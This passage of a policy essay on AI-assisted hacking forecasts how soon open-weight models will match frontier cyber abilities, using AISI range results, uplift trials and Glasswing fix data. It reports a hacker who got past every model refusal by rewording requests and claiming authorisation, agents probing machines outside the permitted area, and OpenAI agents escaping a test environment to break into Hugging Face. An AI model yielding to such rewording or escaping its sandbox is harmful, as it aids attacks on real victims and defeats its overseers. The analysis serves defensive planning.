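The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, although someone without AI had the highest score. These effects are much larger than those in the RAND trial, but these participants weren't complete beginners, since all 40 broke into the outer part of the network. Beginners might gain more from an agent because they have more to learn, or they might gain less because they can't tell when it is going wrong.

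The agent's failure to get further on its own suggests that human direction still mattered, but one run is weak evidence. The records are better evidence. They show that people intervened 1,131 times, most often to tell the model what to do next. The largest share of interventions came after the first break-in, when a less skilled attacker would find it hardest to help.

AI also made people less careful, or at least more likely to attack machines outside the permitted area. Fifteen of the 20 people with AI did so, compared with two of those without it. Criminals don't work under such limits, but an agent that probes the wrong machines gives defenders more chances to notice it.

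In a hacking contest run by the training company Hack The Box, 120 teams that used AI agents and 958 that did not competed on 36 challenges. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports large gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports from the same data that AI's advantage shrinks as human expertise grows. Teams chose whether to use AI, so differences between those that did and those that did not could explain either pattern, and the contest can't settle whether novices gain most.

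### Do attackers need the new abilities?

Many attackers don't need new exploits. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) argued in September that zero-day use had not risen and that criminals were still making plenty of money from flaws several years old. This fits the model of work-averse attackers. Sanabria also objects that AI benchmarks usually leave out costs and active defenders.

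Anthropic's September report largely supports this. It found attackers using stolen passwords, unpatched equipment, exposed services and phishing, but no operation that depended on an entirely new technique. The hacktivist and the students did find unknown flaws with AI's help, but two cases don't show that AI-assisted zero-days have become common. The objection about cost is weaker for simple targets, because RAND's whole set of challenges cost less than $20.

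Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, is more worried about private use. Until GLM-5.2 came out, an attacker who wanted a capable agent had to use a closed model, whose developer kept records that could later expose the attacker's methods and targets. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that this risk had held attackers back and that an open-weight model like GLM-5.2, which can run on eight high-end AI chips, removes it. He expects criminals to start selling access to such models, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords.

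A simple calculation shows why this could matter even if attackers never use another zero-day. Suppose an attack costs *C*, succeeds with probability *p* and earns *R* if it succeeds. It also carries a chance *q* of exposure through the developer's records, which would cost the attacker *L*. The attack is worth making when:

*pR* > *C* + *qL*

In an example with invented values, a skilled person's attack costs $5,000 in labour and succeeds one time in five, so it is profitable only if the victim is worth more than $25,000. An agent's attack costs $200 and succeeds one time in twenty, which lowers the threshold to $4,000 if there is no risk of exposure. If each attempt has a 1% chance of exposure that would cost the attacker $50,000, the threshold rises to $14,000. A private model would bring it back down to $4,000 if it worked as well and cost no more to run.

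More victims can therefore become worth attacking even if the methods are old and the agent is still worse than a human expert. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) makes a similar prediction about small water, energy, healthcare and local government organisations, which skilled attackers may not have considered worth the effort. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI.

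Saxe may overstate how much the records deterred people. The hacktivist used stolen access keys for a month, which hid the attacks among the traffic of Anthropic's legitimate customers. But Anthropic reconstructed the campaign and published details of its methods, so the risk was real. Private access has problems too, as when one criminal group sold "discounted" access to Claude that was really a different model and also stole its customers' login details.

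Saxe and Sanabria disagree less than they seem to. Saxe accepts that defenders have fixed flaws faster than attackers have exploited new zero-days, and Sanabria expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it can do the whole job. On the evidence so far, Sanabria is right that most attackers don't need new exploits, but the zero-day count is a poor measure of what AI has changed, and the number of victims one person can handle would be a better one.

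Professional penetration testers' use of agents hints at how quickly attackers might adopt them, since testers do similar work and have little reason to hide their tools. In a survey by Yu and colleagues, 159 of 167 people with professional penetration testing experience had used language models for that work in the past year, and 60 of them mainly gave the model a goal and let it plan and carry out the attack. The survey spread through online security communities, so it probably overrepresents enthusiasts.

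### Why missing reports are weak evidence

Nearly everything known about these attacks comes from a developer's records or from files the attackers failed to protect. Anthropic could describe its cases in detail because the attackers used Claude. This is also why Claude appears so often in the known cases, so its frequency is weak evidence of which models attackers prefer. When attackers use a downloaded model, investigators depend on a mistake like the one that exposed the files in the Taiwan case. The victim's records may show fast, automated activity, but investigators usually can't tell from them which model was used.

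Suppose investigators identify the model and publish its name in 2% of attacks that use a private one. Thirty such attacks would produce no reports about 55% of the time, and a hundred would produce none about 13% of the time. The absence of reports is therefore decent evidence that there haven't been hundreds of attacks with GLM-5.3, but almost no evidence that there haven't been a few dozen.

Publication also takes time. Anthropic reported both of its 2025 cases about two months after finding them, and Dream's report came out about a month after the attack on Taiwan. Attacks from October or November 2026 may not be public yet.

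## How long might the next technique take to spread?

An open-weight model will probably be able to repeat the most advanced simulated break-in of 2026 sometime in 2027, with even odds by about mid-July. The target was Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into the simulated company in every completed run. The forecast relies on a few past cases and a guess about the size of the latest jump, so it could easily be off by several months.

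### The parts of a forecast

Before a technique reaches real attacks, a weaker model has to gain the capability, someone has to elicit it, and attackers have to start using it. If these stages took *C*, *E* and *U* months and each began only when the previous one ended, the total delay would be *C* + *E* + *U* months.

That sum usually overestimates the time, because people can start on the later stages before the earlier ones are finished. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes a harness that its engineers developed with Claude Opus 4.6 to find flaws in Firefox. The harness was already finding serious flaws when they got access to Mythos Preview, and switching models was then trivial. Attackers can prepare in the same way, by building a harness around today's open-weight model and waiting for a better one.

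Let *H* be the time until a suitable harness exists, and *R* the time needed for work that can start only once the new model is out. The first repetition comes after max(*C*, *H*) + *R* months. If the model takes six months, the harness four and the final adjustments one, the delay is seven months, instead of the eleven it would be if each step waited for the last. Finishing the harness sooner would not shorten the delay, because the model takes longer.

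Sometimes a system is limited by its harness rather than its model. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the consulting firm Booz Allen tested whether models could break into a live network, only Claude Mythos finished. Other models caught up when given a cheap harness, so at least some of them had probably been capable enough before.

Published capability lags already include some elicitation, because testers give every model a harness and several attempts. Adding the full elicitation time to such a lag would count part of that time twice.

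Adding up typical delays can also give a date that is too early. Suppose one stage must finish before the next begins, and each takes three months on average, with a constant chance of finishing in any given month. Each stage has an even chance of finishing within 2.1 months. Adding those figures gives 4.2 months, but the two stages together need 5.0 months for an even chance of finishing, because a long delay in either one delays the whole process. None of this applies to an attacker who can jailbreak the frontier model, since that attacker doesn't need a weaker model.

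### Cases that have not happened yet

An average of past delays leaves out every technique that has not yet spread, which makes spread look faster than it is. Statisticians call these cases censored, meaning we know only that the delay is longer than the time observed so far.

AISI's second cyber range, Cooling Tower, is a possible example. AISI found that the newer version of Mythos Preview solved it in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Nobody appears to have published a success by an open-weight model. With The Last Ones, exploit building and Zero Energy, that makes four cases:

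| First frontier success | Delay until an open-weight model's weights came out |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview on The Last Ones | 111 days (Kimi K3) |
| Mythos Preview at exploit building | 143 days (GLM-5.3) |
| Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower | More than 242 days |
| GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy | More than 93 days |

The first three delays start on 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the last starts on 3 September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Delays that have not yet ended are counted up to 5 December.

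The two techniques that have spread took an average of 127 days. If every technique has the same constant chance of spreading on any given day, the best estimate of the average delay is the total waiting time for all techniques, including those that have not yet spread, divided by the number that have. That is 589 days divided by two, or about 295 days.

The longer figure is probably too long. An open-weight model might already be able to solve Cooling Tower without anyone having tested it or published the result. The chance of success also isn't constant, since developers rarely catch up in the first few weeks. But 127 days is too short for the next technique, because it describes only the techniques that spread quickly.

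### When the frontier jumps

An average lag works as a forecast only if the leading models keep improving at their usual pace. Suppose open-weight developers are normally *L* months behind, and a new closed model jumps ahead by *J* months of normal progress. If the open-weight developers keep improving at their old pace, they will need *L* + *J* months to match it.

Mythos Preview seemed to be such a jump. Epoch AI had put it about seven months ahead of the trend on its cyber index, so with the usual lag of five months, an open-weight model should have taken about a year to match it. GLM-5.3 nearly matched it at building exploits in less than five months. On Epoch's broader index, Barry placed GLM-5.3 level with closed models from six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so those models would date from January or February, before Mythos Preview. The jump therefore seems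 to have lengthened the lag in general cyber ability but not in exploit building, where Z.ai's training had an unusually large effect.

Some jumps in test results come from the way the test is scored. Small gains in reliability add up over a long attack, so steady improvement can look like a sudden breakthrough. A weaker model that improves at its normal pace will appear to make the same jump a few months later. If the jump reflects a new kind of skill, weaker models could take much longer to match it.

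GPT-6 Astra's results could fit either explanation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July. On short challenges, the average success rate rose from 94% to 100% in network attack and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, but barely changed in avoiding detection (51% and 52%). But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so the short challenges may have been too easy to show how much the newer model had improved.

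### What the models did in Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no weak route built in for models to find.

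The models started on a machine connected to the network, with no login details. AISI told them only their goal, which was to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows systems and prove it by recovering one administrator's password in scrambled form (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
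| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do in its ranges before. Because they developed their attacks against particular defences, a copy of one successful attack would be of little use against another company. A weaker model would need to be able to do this kind of research itself to repeat the result elsewhere.

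Several conditions made the attack easier. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to protect. The range had automated defences, but nobody was watching for intruders, and the software lacked the latest fixes. One Windows protection was off, as were OpenAI's safeguards. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, so Zero Energy is probably better defended than The Last Ones but still easier to attack than the best-defended real networks.

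### A forecast for Zero Energy

For this forecast, an open-weight model counts as matching GPT-6 Astra if it reaches AISI's goal without human help in at least 10 of 12 completed runs. It must start from the same position in the same version of the range and use no more tokens than GPT-6 Astra was allowed. AISI, or another tester with access to the range, must publish the result. The match dates from the day anyone could first download the model's weights.

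The version of the range matters because AISI plans to change it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the next version will test separately whether a model can break in from outside and whether it can spread from an existing foothold. A success on that version would not be comparable to a success on the current one.

Requiring a perfect record would be too strict, because a model that succeeds 95% of the time has a 46% chance of failing at least once in 12 runs. The same model has a 98% chance of succeeding at least 10 times. Requiring only one success would be too lenient, and a model would probably meet that standard earlier. GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes in 11 runs don't prove that it is perfect, since a model with a true success rate of 76% would do as well about one time in twenty.

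The delay starts on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying customers would get it within days. AISI measured lags of 4 to 7 months in 2026 and 6 to 10 months in 2025. A lag of 4 to 10 months would end between 3 January and 3 July 2027.

To turn this range into probabilities, I use three scenarios:

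- **Ordinary lag (40%).** The lag has an 80% chance of falling between 4 and 10 months, and a median of 6.3. It follows a log-normal distribution, which allows for a few very long delays.
- **Frontier jump (45%).** GPT-6 Astra was far enough ahead of the trend to double every lag, so the median is 12.6 months. This is roughly what a seven-month jump like Mythos Preview's would add.
- **No published weights (15%).** No developer that builds such a model publishes its weights before the end of 2027.

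I also assume that no open-weight model had the ability by 5 December, although AISI has tested only OpenAI's models on the range.

| By the end of | Ordinary lag | Frontier jump | All three scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 7% | Under 1% | 3% |
| March 2027 | 58% | 4% | 25% |
| June 2027 | 89% | 24% | 47% |
| September 2027 | 98% | 52% | 62% |
| December 2027 | Over 99% | 74% | 73% |

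The weights are judgements. The jump gets the most weight because the best open-weight models still had a lot of improving to do. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on *ExploitBench* and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol then failed Zero Energy every time. Lags on long attacks have also been near the upper end of the range, at seven months in AISI's tests and eight in Irregular's.

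But people with inside knowledge have repeatedly underestimated the pace of progress. Anthropic predicted that models like Mythos Preview would take at least six months to become widely available, but GLM-5.3's weights came out 98 days later. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, expected Zero Energy to hold for "a lot longer". Moving 20 percentage points from the jump to the ordinary lag would raise the June figure from 47% to 60%, and moving them the other way would lower it to 34%.

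The public may learn of a success well after it becomes possible. AISI published its Zero Energy results 89 days after GPT-6 Astra's release. With a similar delay, a model released in March could meet the criterion without the public knowing until June.

A date for real attacks is much harder to give. After researchers first showed AI breaking into a simulated network, well-prepared attackers needed five to eight months to carry out real attacks. If the weights came out in mid-July 2027, final adjustments took a month and attackers then needed the same five to eight months, the first attacks would come between January and April 2028. Existing attack frameworks could shorten this, and the first attack could come at any time if someone jailbreaks a closed model. A model that beats Zero Energy might also fail against a company whose security staff notice it.

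### What withholding can buy

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She argues that trying to stop AI capabilities from spreading is a poor long-term strategy, because reaching any given level of capability keeps getting cheaper, and that governments and companies should instead use the buffer to prepare. On this view, withholding a model is useful if it lengthens the buffer or gives defenders a head start within it.

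Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving defenders access to Mythos Preview, mainly gives them a head start. It began on 7 April with about 50 partners, and Anthropic expanded it in June (Davison, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, 2026). Keeping Mythos Preview from the public could delay jailbreaks and distillation, but not Z.ai's own training. OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra. It first released the model only to businesses so that they could deal with vulnerabilities (Semafor, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026), and it reserved the strongest cyber abilities for trusted testers.

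Withholding models can also hurt defenders. The US government's export-control order of June 2026 took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline, including for defenders who relied on them. The order may have prevented other developers from distilling these models for a few weeks, but there is no sign that it delayed an open-weight model. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about two months after the order.

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, which is long enough to check a model's safeguards but too short to help defenders repair much software. The Firefox fixes in Anthropic's study took a median of 19 days to go from public code to a release. Even if Z.ai's security partners had found a flaw and Mozilla had fixed it on the first day, the flaw would often still have been on users' computers when the weights came out.

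### How many flaws did Glasswing fix?

By early November, Anthropic's public records marked only 217 of its 37,966 findings in open-source software as fixed, or 0.6%. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had examined the same records two months earlier, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives the newer figures:

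| | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

In those two months, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner for open-source software. The models were finding possible flaws much faster than people could check and repair them.

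However, the 0.6% figure is too harsh a measure of the maintainers, because they could not fix flaws they had not heard about. By September, Anthropic had reported only 2,096 findings to them, and they had fixed about one in ten of those. Part of the delay therefore occurred at Anthropic, before it reported the flaws.

The records also miss much of the programme. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis that disputes part of VulnCheck's reading, points out that the records cover only Anthropic's own reports to open-source projects. They leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products.

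Firefox 150 alone fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found, more than the total in Anthropic's records, which shows how much those records can leave out. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity. It fixed 423 security flaws of all kinds in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code. A small volunteer project could not fix this many flaws so quickly, even with the same model.

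Some preparation protects against flaws that nobody has found yet. Mozilla had changed Firefox's design to stop one type of escape from its sandbox. When its engineers later read the records of the AI models' attempts, they saw many failed attempts at that type of escape. Such a change remains useful after the buffer ends, while a list of fixed flaws is little help in judging the ones that remain. GLM-5.3 still found an unpublished flaw in Firefox that autumn.

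A longer buffer helps only if fixes come out during it. Suppose a software maker publishes a fix 30 days into the buffer, and users install it at the rate used earlier for older patches, which protects 90% of machines within 180 days of the fix's release. When a 143-day buffer ends, 24% of machines are still exposed. Another 60 days would cut that to 11%.

### Models kept inside companies

Defenders can have less time to prepare than the delay between the first strong model and the weaker one, because companies test their models internally first. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI said its preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the top level of its risk framework, and it then slowed the release to add safety testing. The ability to solve Zero Energy therefore probably existed before 3 September, although OpenAI has not published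 the date of its first internal success on a comparable task.

If a company keeps a model internal for three months after it first succeeds with a technique, and an open-weight developer takes seven months from that success to match it, outsiders see a lag of only four months. Defenders outside the company lose those three months of preparation unless the company warns them or gives them early access.

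Keeping a model internal does not remove all the risk either, because an accident inside the company can expose a real target to a new technique before any weaker model has caught up. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an ExploitGym test environment and broke into Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra was not involved.

### Unequal computing power

As training becomes more efficient, more developers can reach a given level of ability with the computing power they have, but those with the most computing power can also build something better. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown call these the access effect and the performance effect, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Because of the performance effect, the developers with the most computing power will usually discover dangerous capabilities first.

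If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every *M* months, a developer with 1/*K* of the leader's computing power reaches the leader's present level after *M* × log₂ *K* months. The United States has roughly 5.3 times as much high-end AI computing power as China. With the earlier estimates of *M*, that difference implies a lag of 4.8 months if the requirement halves every two months, and 14 to 19 months if it halves every six to eight.

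The measured cyber lag of four to seven months fits the faster estimate. It would also fit a slower one if Chinese developers learn from American models or concentrate their computing power on a few large training runs. National totals of computing power are only a rough guide to what a single company can use. Still, under the formula, export controls on chips could lengthen the buffer more than withholding one model does, because they also increase *K* for every later model.

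Which effect matters more depends on the target. The access effect matters more for a company that never installs security fixes, because it is in danger as soon as a model good enough to attack it becomes widely available, even if the leading models are much better by then. If a browser's makers continuously search it for flaws with the best closed model, attackers using a weaker model have to find something the stronger one missed. The performance effect may then protect users for as long as the defenders keep their lead and release fixes promptly.

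### If developers stop publishing weights

The forecast could also be wrong if the developers able to build such a model decide not to publish its weights. Moonshot and Z.ai still publish theirs, but both have treated cyber ability as a reason for caution. Moonshot has removed hacking material from its training, and Z.ai delayed releasing its weights.

The route would close only if nearly all of these developers kept their models closed. If three developers could each build a model that meets the Zero Energy criterion by the end of 2027, and each independently had a 50% chance of keeping it closed, the chance that all three would do so is 12.5%, close to the forecast's 15%. Their decisions are not really independent, because a Chinese government rule or a serious attack using an open-weight model could change several companies' minds at once. The chance that all three keep their models closed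 could therefore be much higher, but it would have to rise to nearly 60% to halve the forecast's chance of success by June.

Developers could also delay publishing weights rather than withhold them permanently. A six-month delay would help defenders far more than Z.ai's two weeks, but customers could meanwhile move to a competitor that published immediately. A developer that delayed alone would risk losing customers without giving defenders much more time, because that time runs out once anyone publishes a capable model.

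### Does open-weight progress make restriction moot?

For ordinary hacking, Uren is largely right that restricting frontier models no longer achieves much. His best example is a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker often gave only vague instructions, and the models did the technical work. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request as a violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. The hacker got around every refusal by rewording the request and insisting the work was authorised. Uren thinks Qwen 3.6, a model people can run on their own computers, could have done the same job.

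Uren concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle", and that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their desk. But when he wrote this in June 2026, he also accepted that open-weight models could not yet run fully automated campaigns. The example concerns attacks that open-weight models could already carry out, so it doesn't show that restriction is useless for abilities they still lack. A month later, UK AISI / CAISI found that Kimi K3 could not build a single complete exploit on *ExploitBench*.

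Uren's own remedy, better security across government and business, also takes time. AISI says the lag gives defenders who can use the most capable closed models time to prepare, and Mozilla used it well. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether the defenders who most need the time can use it. Large software makers can, but many open-source maintainers have not been able to keep up with the reports, and some organisations will not install the resulting fixes for months.

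Restricting access for a few months seems worthwhile for a jump in ability like GPT-6 Astra's, provided that defenders keep access and someone pays for the repairs. Restriction is much harder to justify when open-weight models already have the same abilities, or when it also takes the tools away from defenders, as it did in June. Based on the forecast above, organisations with networks like Zero Energy's should plan for a model that can break into those networks to become publicly downloadable between early 2027 and early 2028.
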